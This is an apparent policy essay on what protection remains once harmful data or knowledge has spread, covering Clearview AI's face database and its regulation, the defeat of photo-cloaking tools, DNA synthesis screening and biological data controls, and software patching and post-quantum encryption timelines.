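The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview appealed. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the company has no presence in the UK and no UK police customers.

In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction over Clearview, because the company's work for foreign governments fell outside UK data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that Clearview's work is related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that supplying foreign police does not exempt it.

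Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). The company argued that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). A photograph rarely shows where its subject lives, so Clearview might have to delete far more than its pictures of UK residents to be sure of complying.

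If the regulator wins on jurisdiction, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine and the order were justified. Clearview's database has roughly tripled since the regulator issued both. A court order in 2027 could still help people whose pictures the company has not yet found, but the number of such people shrinks with each year of litigation.

### The Illinois settlement

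The law has changed Clearview's behaviour more in the United States, where the company is based. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting people's face templates, and lets individuals sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing never to offer its database to most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States. It also agreed not to sell access to state or local authorities in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

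The settlement did not require Clearview to delete its database, and federal agencies and police in other states could still use it. Cushing and Masnick describe the immigration agency ICE as a customer. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations.

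A stalker or employer cannot simply buy a Clearview account to identify someone, and this protects people whether Clearview scraped their pictures in 2019 or will scrape them next year. Some of this protection is lost because the stalker or employer can instead use PimEyes, another face-search engine, which is open to the public.

### The EU ban on untargeted scraping

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security-camera footage. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

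The ban on expanding databases mainly benefits people whose pictures no scraper has collected yet, such as a child who first appears on a school website in 2027. It also helps some people who are already in a database, because without new pictures their entries gradually become out of date. The ban does least for adults with many pictures already in a database, though data protection law still gives them a right to ask for deletion.

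The ban has several gaps. It covers creating and expanding a database, so only other laws can restrict searches of an existing one. It does not cover targeted collection, such as gathering pictures of one named suspect. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude scraping to train image generators that produce fictional faces, so a child's picture can still end up in a training collection.

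The Act may also fail to cover companies outside the EU. It applies to systems that companies sell or people use in the EU, and to systems whose output people use there. If an American company scrapes a Belgian school's website and sells searches only to American police, it can argue that none of these conditions applies. Data protection law may be more useful here because it can cover foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. The UK case concerns the same question under a closely related law.

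### How long an old photograph stays useful

An adult's photograph can identify them for many years. Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain of Michigan State University tested commercial software on police photographs of the same people taken years apart. When set to wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the software could still recognise 99% of people after about six years. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that pictures of someone at 20 can reliably identify them at 30.

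Children's faces change faster than adults'. Keivan Bahmani and Stephanie Schuckers of Clarkson University photographed children repeatedly and tested a recent model, MagFace, on the photos. It recognised 98.3% of pairs showing the same child six months apart and 94.9% of those three years apart, so the share it missed tripled. The test used a more lenient threshold than the adult test, wrongly matching one in 1,000 pairs of strangers.

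The decline is much greater over longer periods. Debayan Deb and colleagues, also at Michigan State, matched pictures of child celebrities taken more than ten years apart. The better of two models ranked the right person first 60.7% of the time. Adding a program that predicts how a face's template changes with age raised this to 66.1%.

These tests probably overstate how well an old picture works in a very large database. If a search engine with 60 billion pictures wrongly matched one stranger in 10,000, each search would return about 6 million wrong pictures. It therefore needs a much stricter setting, which also rejects more correct matches between old and new pictures. But a company that has kept a child's picture can try again as models improve.

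New pictures also help a search engine recognise people as they age. If a scraper has a captioned picture of a girl at five and nothing else until she is 18, the search engine may well fail to recognise her as an adult. But if a sports club posts her team photograph every year, the engine only has to match pictures taken a year apart, and it may not even need to do that, because each caption can name her.

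### Who can still gain?

Children have the most to gain from protection, since many have no pictures in a search database, and the faces of those who do may change enough as they grow that the old pictures no longer match. Because children are born every year, this resembles the earlier case of steady exposure, and a policy can still be worthwhile if it starts late.

Adults with few pictures online can also gain, because the first clear, named photograph makes a person searchable and the fiftieth adds little. If most new photographs show people who are already easy to find, a rule that kept half of them away from scrapers would protect fewer people than it might seem. Schools, sports clubs and employers could do more by asking people whether they want to appear at all before publishing a first photograph of them.

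A school can leave out names, put its photographs behind a login, or cover the faces. Each of these steps makes it harder to use the pictures for sexual deepfakes. Leaving out names is the weakest protection because a search engine may match a picture to a named one elsewhere.

An adult whose only online pictures are 15 years old gains something from keeping new ones offline, but less than a teenager would. Someone who appears in hundreds of recent pictures gains almost nothing from hiding the next one, and depends on having pictures deleted or searches limited.

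### Why cloaking gave little lasting protection

Several research groups have tried to let people post photographs without becoming searchable. Fawkes, which people had downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, makes small changes to a picture that are hard for a person to see but alter its template. If all of someone's online pictures have been changed this way, an ordinary security camera picture of that person should no longer match them. LowKey is a similar program.

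Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both programs on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They treated 20 of the celebrities, one at a time, as the user, cloaking all the pictures that person would have posted online and searching with uncloaked ones. With an older recognition model, searches failed 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without protection.

The researchers then defeated the programs in two ways. First, they ran Fawkes and LowKey on public pictures of other people and trained the model to give each cloaked picture a template like the original's. Searches for users of the programs then failed no more often than searches for anyone else. A search company could do the same, since anyone can use the programs.

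The second way was to wait for better models. An updated Fawkes from April 2021 completely fooled the model it was designed against, but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against an adapted version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. MagFace's developers had trained it on MS-Celeb-1M, so the withdrawn pictures helped defeat Fawkes, which other people were using to protect themselves.

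A user can't restore protection by switching to a better cloak, because the scraper still has the old pictures. When the researchers cloaked half of a person's pictures with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, searches failed only 6% of the time. Leaving a single picture uncloaked could greatly reduce the protection, and most adults can't control every picture that friends and employers post.

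The experiments used tidy collections with only one person cloaking at a time, which may have made the search company's task easier. But the timing problem remains, because a cloak has to work against every model built while the person's face stays recognisable, and the search company needs only one that defeats it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that cloaking can harm people if it persuades them to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

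### Deletion and opt-outs

People already in a database can ask the company to delete their pictures. This works best when only one company holds the pictures and it stops scraping. If the company keeps scraping, its software may find the same picture again the next week.

Clearview's Illinois settlement requires the company to let residents opt out of appearing in search results. A resident uploads a photograph, and Clearview uses a template made from it to recognise and hide matching pictures. This means Clearview has to keep a template of someone who wanted to leave the database. A child might also need to submit a new picture every few years, because the old template would stop matching her face.

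Deleting face templates is not enough if the company keeps the photographs, because it can compute the templates again from them. In 2021 Facebook announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people, but it kept the pictures they had posted.

Few people opt out of a service they have never heard of, so opt-outs mainly help the well informed. Requiring consent before collection would also protect everyone else.

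### Orders to destroy trained models

Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model it trained on photographs it had no right to use. The best-known case involved Everalbum, a US company that ran the photo storage app Ever. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. It also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

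In 2021 the commission ordered Everalbum to delete those photographs, the templates of users who had not agreed to face recognition, and any models it had developed using either. Everalbum could comply because it still controlled the models.

By then the company had renamed itself Paravision and said it already had a newer model that did not use the Ever photographs. The order could not stop the newer model from recognising Ever's former users, and Dulhanty and Wong's four-point gap suggests that destroying the old model did little to protect them from being identified.

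The greater benefit is probably deterrence. A company that could lose an expensive model has a reason to ask for consent before training the next one. Asking for consent protects later users' privacy, though it does not make them harder to recognise.

### Compensation

Compensation can make scraping less profitable, though it can't remove a face from a database. Illinois law allows damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. Clearview could not have paid this to everyone in its database. In March 2025, a federal judge therefore approved a settlement that gave people across the United States a claim to 23% of the company's value, a share then worth about $52 million. Split among 100 million people, that would be about 50 cents each before legal fees.

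A claim of this kind is also worth more if Clearview grows, so it gives the people in the database a financial interest in the success of the company that scraped their pictures. It gives Clearview little reason to change its practices.

In the UK, people may find it difficult to show that being in a database harmed them enough to deserve compensation. In *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), a pension administrator sent 432 police officers' statements to old addresses, and the UK Supreme Court has to decide whether data protection claims must reach a minimum level of seriousness. Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* reports that lawyers think the case could make mass claims possible again. If there is no minimum, people whose faces were scraped could sue more easily, but they would still need a defendant that a UK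 court could make pay.

### Limits on searches

Limits on who may search a database, and for what purpose, protect people already in it as well as those added later. They can also protect people who were never in it. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, for five years from using face recognition for security. Its system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters because they resembled someone on its list.

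Suppose a face database contains a million people, 100,000 more are added each year, and one person in 1,000 is harmed each year because someone searches for them. These numbers are invented. A scraping ban that keeps out half of the new people would prevent 50 cases of harm in its first full year and 500 in its tenth, because the number of people it has kept out grows each year. A limit on searches that stops half of the harmful ones would prevent 550 cases in the first year and 1,000 in the tenth.

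With both policies in place, 1.5 million people would be in the database after ten years instead of 2 million, and the searches would harm 750 of them that year instead of 2,000. The search limit does more at first because it covers everyone, but the ban still prevents much of the remaining harm.

Useful rules could limit police searches to serious crimes, require a judge's approval, and forbid arrests based on a match alone. The search company would also have to record every search, so that an inspector could find officers who looked up a neighbour or a former partner. European regulators could enforce these rules against their own police forces even if Clearview never paid a fine.

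Lifting limits on face searches is easier than collecting photographs that were never in the database. A new government can allow searches that the last one banned, which immediately puts everyone in the database at risk again. Anyone who stole the database would ignore the limits. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* reported that ClarityCheck, an image-search and identity service, had left more than 9 million images in an exposed database.

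Search companies should have to delete pictures after a fixed period, and pictures of children sooner than those of adults. If a company deleted each picture of a child after three years and could not scrape new ones, a thief who copied its database when the child turned 18 would find no pictures from her early childhood.

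## What protection remains after a dangerous biological finding is published?

No one can take back a published biological finding, but a person who has read it usually still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to harm anyone. Governments and companies can control access to some of these. Vaccines, early detection and protective equipment also help, no matter who knows about the finding.

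If nobody can yet use a dangerous biological finding, a policy that starts years after its publication can still protect almost everyone. This is rarely true of published model weights or scraped photographs.

### Why knowledge is seldom enough

Published methods leave out much of what scientists learn by practice, which is one reason laboratories often struggle to repeat each other's experiments. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Now that novices can ask AI models questions, those failures are weaker evidence that a lack of practical knowledge would prevent an attack.

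Adler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, accepts in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that getting laboratory materials may be more of a bottleneck than people believed, but does not want to rely on it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific background make biological weapons, and Adler expected open-weight models, which anyone can download, to catch up. Open-weight models have since overtaken Opus 4 at hacking, so it would be unwise to assume they are still behind it in biology.

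Controls on materials become more valuable as knowledge spreads. Suppose an attacker has to learn what to do, get the materials and do the laboratory work, with a 10% chance of success at each step. The chance of completing all three is 0.1%. If AI makes the first step certain, the chance rises to 1%. A control that halves the chance of getting the materials halves the total in both cases, but it prevents ten times as much harm in the second. (The numbers are invented, and the argument is weaker if AI also helps people with the other steps.)

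Most of the policy debate is about one material, synthetic DNA. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence as text and receives the DNA by post. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key chokepoint because it is where digital designs become physical. Companies that screen orders compare each one with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

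Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site. James Diggans, who works on biosecurity for a DNA supplier, says in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the makers of these machines can screen their customers too, adding another layer of control.

### Two disputes over influenza research

When scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, a US biosecurity advisory board reviewed the work and supported publication, and the journals withheld nothing important. After that, protection had to come from defences against influenza and from legal controls on the virus itself, which the US government introduced in the month of publication.

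In December 2011 the board took a different view of two papers on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals, asking the researchers to publish their conclusions but leave out key methods and data. Officials hoped to use the delay to weigh the risks and set up a system for sharing the details only with scientists and health agencies that needed them. They failed to set one up, and in March 2012 the board withdrew its objection after reading revised versions. The papers appeared in May and June, about four and six months after the board's request.

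The delay probably protected few people, because it ended before any new vaccine or control on materials was ready. The researchers also paused related experiments for about a year, which at least postponed further findings.

### Repairing DNA screening in confidence

Microsoft researchers later used a longer delay to fix a problem they had found. In 2023 they discovered that open-source AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognised them reliably. They described the weakness in a technical report on 27 October, according to Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*. The Tech (2025) reports that a US National Security Council biosecurity official who had read their paper advised them not to distribute it.

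Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked with people who could repair the DNA screening software, including its developers and DNA suppliers. They published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) almost two years after the first report, once updated software was in use.

Before the repair, the screening tools missed thousands of redesigned variants. Afterwards, they flagged on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the original proteins. The researchers predicted by computer which variants would work but did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that two of four repaired tools performed robustly in a harder test and that upgrades improved the other two.

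Wittmann and colleagues also kept the most sensitive data and code out of the public paper. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews requests for them. It sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it would be if misused, and applicants must show who they are and why they need it. The H5N1 researchers had no such system in 2012.

The repair worked largely because a few organisations could carry it out. A small group updated the software, and every supplier that installed the update protected the public without anyone else having to act. Much less could have been done in the same two years if thousands of laboratories had needed new equipment. The repair doesn't affect suppliers that don't screen their orders.

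### Controlling data that do not exist yet

Biological AI models learn from data such as genetic sequences and measurements of what proteins do. Some of these data could help a model design something dangerous, and nobody can withdraw data that are already public. Several researchers therefore propose controlling access to certain new data to make future models less dangerous than they would otherwise be.

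*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 proposal in the journal *Science*, asks governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, are modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Data at level 0 stay open to everyone, and restrictions tighten as the risk rises. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, includes an estimate that the restrictions would cover about 1% of biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework in more detail.

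Pannu wants legitimate researchers to keep their access, but in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) she objects to posting such data on the internet "where no one can track who downloads it". She adds that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

Some evidence suggests that leaving data out of training can make biological models less dangerous. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the developers of two model families, Evo and ESM, excluded data such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept their useful abilities. However, those genomes are already public, so others can add them by fine-tuning the models, just as a user can give a filtered language model the facts it lacks. Controls on new data avoid this problem as long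 as the data never leak.

### When are existing data enough?

Withholding future data limits future models only if the data already public are not enough to make a model useful to an attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches that point once it has learned from 100,000 measurements of some kind, and that laboratories publish 10,000 new ones a year. A policy then restricts access to three quarters of the new measurements.

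| Measurements needed | Already public | Years until enough are public, without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 8 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 3 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

The controls gain 24 years in the first row, but only three in the second because most of the data are already public. The last two rows show what happens if better training methods reduce the amount of data a model needs. Real figures aren't available because no one knows how much data a dangerous model would need. That uncertainty is a reason to adopt any controls early, since they lose value as public data accumulate and methods improve.

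How much protection remains also depends on the field. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) discusses a report by the US National Academies, which found that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Controls on new data can probably do little about abilities that depend mainly on protein structures, because scientists have been publishing these structures for decades. Controls could do more where laboratories have yet to make the measurements, especially if the work is expensive and only well-equipped laboratories can do it.

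Restricted data can also leak. If 100 approved laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. A model trained on restricted data may also reveal some of what it learned, so publishing its weights could undo the restriction. Such a model would need its own controls, and NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes these, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools.

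The most serious objection is that restrictions could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection to the data levels, though its author thinks well of the proposal. Scientists published the coronavirus's genome in January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines within days. If researchers had waited three weeks for permission, many people could have died as a result. A workable system would therefore have to approve laboratories before an emergency and let health authorities release data immediately when an outbreak begins.

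### Screening rules in the US, EU and UK

Published findings remain available even if controls on new data work, so DNA screening is still necessary. As of December 2026, none of the three jurisdictions has a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen.

| | Current position | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers without federal life-science funding |
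| European Union | Proposed law under discussion | No EU-wide duty yet, and national rules differ or don't exist |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Suppliers can choose not to follow it |

The US government's first guidance on nucleic acid screening, issued in 2010, was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how a 2023 executive order made screening a condition of federal funding and a 2025 order left that requirement uncertain.

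Under the stricter November policy, people who receive federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST, a federal standards agency, has tested. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

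New benchtop synthesizers will have to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes they will. But NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This is a large gap, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant.

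In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that the policy covers new benchtop synthesizers but not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back existing machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require it. Published weights pose a similar but larger problem, since they do not wear out as machines eventually do. Gronvall also notes that synthesis is not the only way to obtain or alter DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have the money to do its new work in time.

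Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap for private buyers. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Large US suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, partly because companies that screen now have to compete with companies that don't. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills and pass the result early in its next term, which starts in January 2027. A law would also be harder for a future president to reverse than an executive policy.

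The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require screening and reporting. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. In November the European Parliament adopted its position on related rules for genetically modified microbes, and Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026) reports that negotiations begin on 7 December. Until the Act takes effect, a supplier's duties depend on the country it operates in.

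The UK government describes its guidance for users and suppliers of synthetic DNA as voluntary. In August 2026, ministers were considering legislation that could require checks on customers, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

### How much can screening prevent?

Screening is cheap compared with the harm from even one serious outbreak. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar result in the United States. Such figures depend heavily on a guess about how likely an attack is, so they are better evidence of screening's low cost than of the exact amount it saves. Free screening software has also reduced the cost for small suppliers.

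The larger uncertainty is whether attackers will move to suppliers that don't screen. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, as Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Even then, a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen might avoid screening entirely. The funder therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies would let an order through. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to check whether the policy works.

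Screening rules in one country can reduce the shift of orders to less strict suppliers abroad if those suppliers want to sell in that country. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the US could spread screening abroad without a treaty by making it a condition of access to the US market. The effect will be weaker while the US rules cover only federally funded buyers, because a foreign company can give up those customers and keep the rest.

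### Vaccines, detection and protective equipment

Defences against disease do not depend on identifying the attacker or the published finding involved. They also protect people from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so money spent on them is not wasted if no attack happens. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more spending on vaccines and preparing hospitals. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with detection, response and recovery. Strong defences may also discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed.

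Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If cases double every week, finding an outbreak three weeks sooner means health services start with one eighth as many cases. Hospitals can test patients with unexplained illnesses, and laboratories can look for genetic traces of pathogens in sewage. These methods don't help much unless officials are ready to act on a warning.

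Vaccines can give strong protection, but they take time and usually work against only one disease or a group of related ones. The first COVID-19 vaccine to pass full clinical trials received authorisation almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and many people in poorer countries waited much longer. A stockpile avoids the wait if it contains the right vaccine. AI may shorten the design stage, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues such uses deserve at least as much attention as the dangers. Clinical trials and manufacturing are harder to speed up.

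Protective equipment can reduce infections before a vaccine is ready. A well-fitting respirator filters airborne particles whatever pathogen they carry, so doctors can use it before anyone has identified the disease. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, preventing 60% of those infections with respirators and cleaner indoor air lowers the average to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. Preventing 40% lowers it only to 1.2, so the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly.

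Attackers should also find it harder to avoid these general defences by switching diseases. An attacker who learns that a country has a vaccine against one disease might choose another, but measures that work against most airborne diseases would leave fewer alternatives. These measures do less against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

Nurses, carers and other people who cannot work from home need respirators first, because they would be exposed to an infection early and often. Governments could stockpile reusable respirators now, at a known cost, and replace worn parts every few years. Hospitals that wait until an outbreak to order them will compete with every other hospital for supplies, as hospitals did in 2020.

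## What can be protected when a flaw in software or encryption becomes known?

Repairing a software flaw protects every system that attackers have not yet reached, but it can't recover data they have already stolen. Replacing a weak encryption method protects only later messages, because anyone who recorded earlier ones can keep them until they can be decrypted.

### From private report to installed patch

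Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to tell defenders about a flaw before attackers learn of it. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who checks the report, then writes and tests a repair, called a patch. They publish the patch and a description of the flaw on an agreed date, traditionally within 90 days so that the maker can't ignore the report. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch.

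The days after a patch comes out are dangerous because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Leaving out a description of the flaw would therefore help only a little.

Attackers sometimes find the flaw first. Mandiant, Google's security company, studied 138 exploited flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and found that attackers had begun exploiting 97 of them before a patch existed.

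A patch can't undo a theft, as the 2017 breach of the US credit agency Equifax shows. A fix for one of its programs came out in March, but Equifax failed to install it everywhere, and in May intruders began stealing records that covered about 147 million people. Repairing the server later kept other attackers out, but it did nothing about the stolen Social Security numbers and dates of birth, which most people keep for life.

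A patch doesn't change stolen passwords or remove an intruder who has already created another way in. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) recalls Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software that exposed passwords and secret keys. Operators had to replace the passwords and keys as well as install the patch.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

According to Mandiant, the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the flaws that criminals were known to be exploiting, and that 8% remained unpatched after a year. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, but their figures suggest that attacks often began weeks before a typical organisation had patched half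 of its flaws.

These figures predate the models of 2026, which have probably further reduced the time attackers need. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws by itself, so work that took a specialist days may now take much less time. In June 2026, intelligence agencies warned that the threat from AI-enabled attacks was months away, not years (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in August (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). These warnings are weaker evidence than measured times would be, because they are forecasts and several of the companies sell AI or security products.

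In their letter, the companies also argue that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). But in Project Glasswing, AI sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

AI probably helps least with flaws in devices that no longer receive updates. Because AI can find flaws in old products as easily as in new ones, the number of known flaws with no patch may be growing.

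### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 systems have the same flaw and attackers learn about it on the day the patch comes out. Each month, attackers break into 5% of the systems that are still vulnerable. At the end of the month, owners patch half of the vulnerable systems that attackers have not broken into. A system that attackers have broken into counts as compromised even if its owner patches it later.

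| Month | Vulnerable at the start | Compromised | Patched in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 238 | 2,256 |
| 3 | 2,256 | 113 | 1,072 |
| 4 | 1,072 | 54 | 509 |

Each month starts with 47.5% as many vulnerable systems as the one before (0.95 × 0.5), so the total number compromised in the end is:

500 / (1 − 0.475) = 952

More generally, if there are N systems, attackers compromise a share a each month and owners then patch a share p of the rest, the total is:

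N × a / (1 − (1 − a) × (1 − p))

If owners patch only 20% of the remaining systems each month, attackers compromise 2,083, more than twice as many.

If owners have time, such as a month, to install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw, fewer systems are vulnerable when the attacks begin.

| Share patched each month | Compromised with no head start | Compromised after a month's head start |
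|---|---|---|
| 50% | 952 | 476 |
| 20% | 2,083 | 1,667 |
| 10% | 3,448 | 3,103 |

A head start halves the damage when owners patch quickly, but reduces it by only a tenth when they patch slowly. Keeping a flaw secret is therefore most useful for software that updates automatically.

If AI doubles the attackers' rate to 10% a month, they compromise 1,818 systems even with the faster patching. To bring the total back down to 952, owners would have to start patching within days. Patching more systems at the end of each month would not be enough, because attackers would already have compromised 1,000 during the first month.

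Systems that never receive a patch add many break-ins to the total. If 800 of the 10,000 systems are never patched, attackers eventually break into all 800, compared with 876 of the other 9,200. Disconnecting or replacing those 800 would prevent nearly half of the break-ins.

Real attacks are less regular, because criminals often try the easiest or most valuable targets first. The example also leaves out systems that people install later with the repaired version.

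### Messages that someone has already recorded

When two computers connect over the internet, they usually start by agreeing on a secret key, a step called key establishment. They then use the key to encrypt their messages. Anyone watching the connection can see the exchange that produces the key, but can't work out the key without solving a very hard mathematical problem. An adversary can record the exchange and the encrypted messages now, and decrypt the messages later if the problem becomes solvable.

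A large quantum computer could solve the math problems that today's most common encryption methods rely on. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, cites the risk that adversaries are collecting US data now to decrypt later. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, says this collection is already happening.

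How much an organisation can still protect depends on how long its messages need to stay secret. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule. An organisation has a problem if:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years its messages must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to change its encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old method.

Suppose an encryption method will be broken in ten years and replacing it takes five. If a hospital's records stay sensitive for 30 years, every record it sends over the next five years could become readable while it is still sensitive. If a company's price offers stay sensitive for only three years, even an offer sent just before the replacement would be out of date by year eight, two years before anyone could read it.

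If the hospital finishes in two years instead of five, it protects three more years of records. It can't protect records that someone has already copied, because encrypting its own files again would not change the copies.

Some people can still limit the harm from recorded messages by making the contents useless. A bank can issue new card numbers, and anyone can change a password they sent last year. This doesn't work for information that can't be changed, such as a patient's diagnosis or the identity of a newspaper's source.

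Digital signatures let a computer check, for example, that an update really comes from the software's maker. Replacing a signature method before it is broken, by contrast, prevents most of the harm, because someone who learns to forge signatures in 2035 can't use them to trick a computer in 2030. The main exceptions are devices such as cars and industrial controllers, which may stay in use for decades and be unable to switch to a new method.

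### The move to post-quantum encryption

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first three main post-quantum standards in August 2024. Replacing the old methods is slow because they are built into browsers, bank machines, phones, and many other products.

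| Set by | Deadline | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems meet its post-quantum requirements |
| White House | End of 2030 | The most important federal systems use post-quantum key establishment |
| White House | End of 2031 | The same systems use post-quantum signatures |
| NIST | After 2030 | The old methods become deprecated, so users should be replacing them |
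| NIST | After 2035 | NIST's standards no longer allow the old methods |

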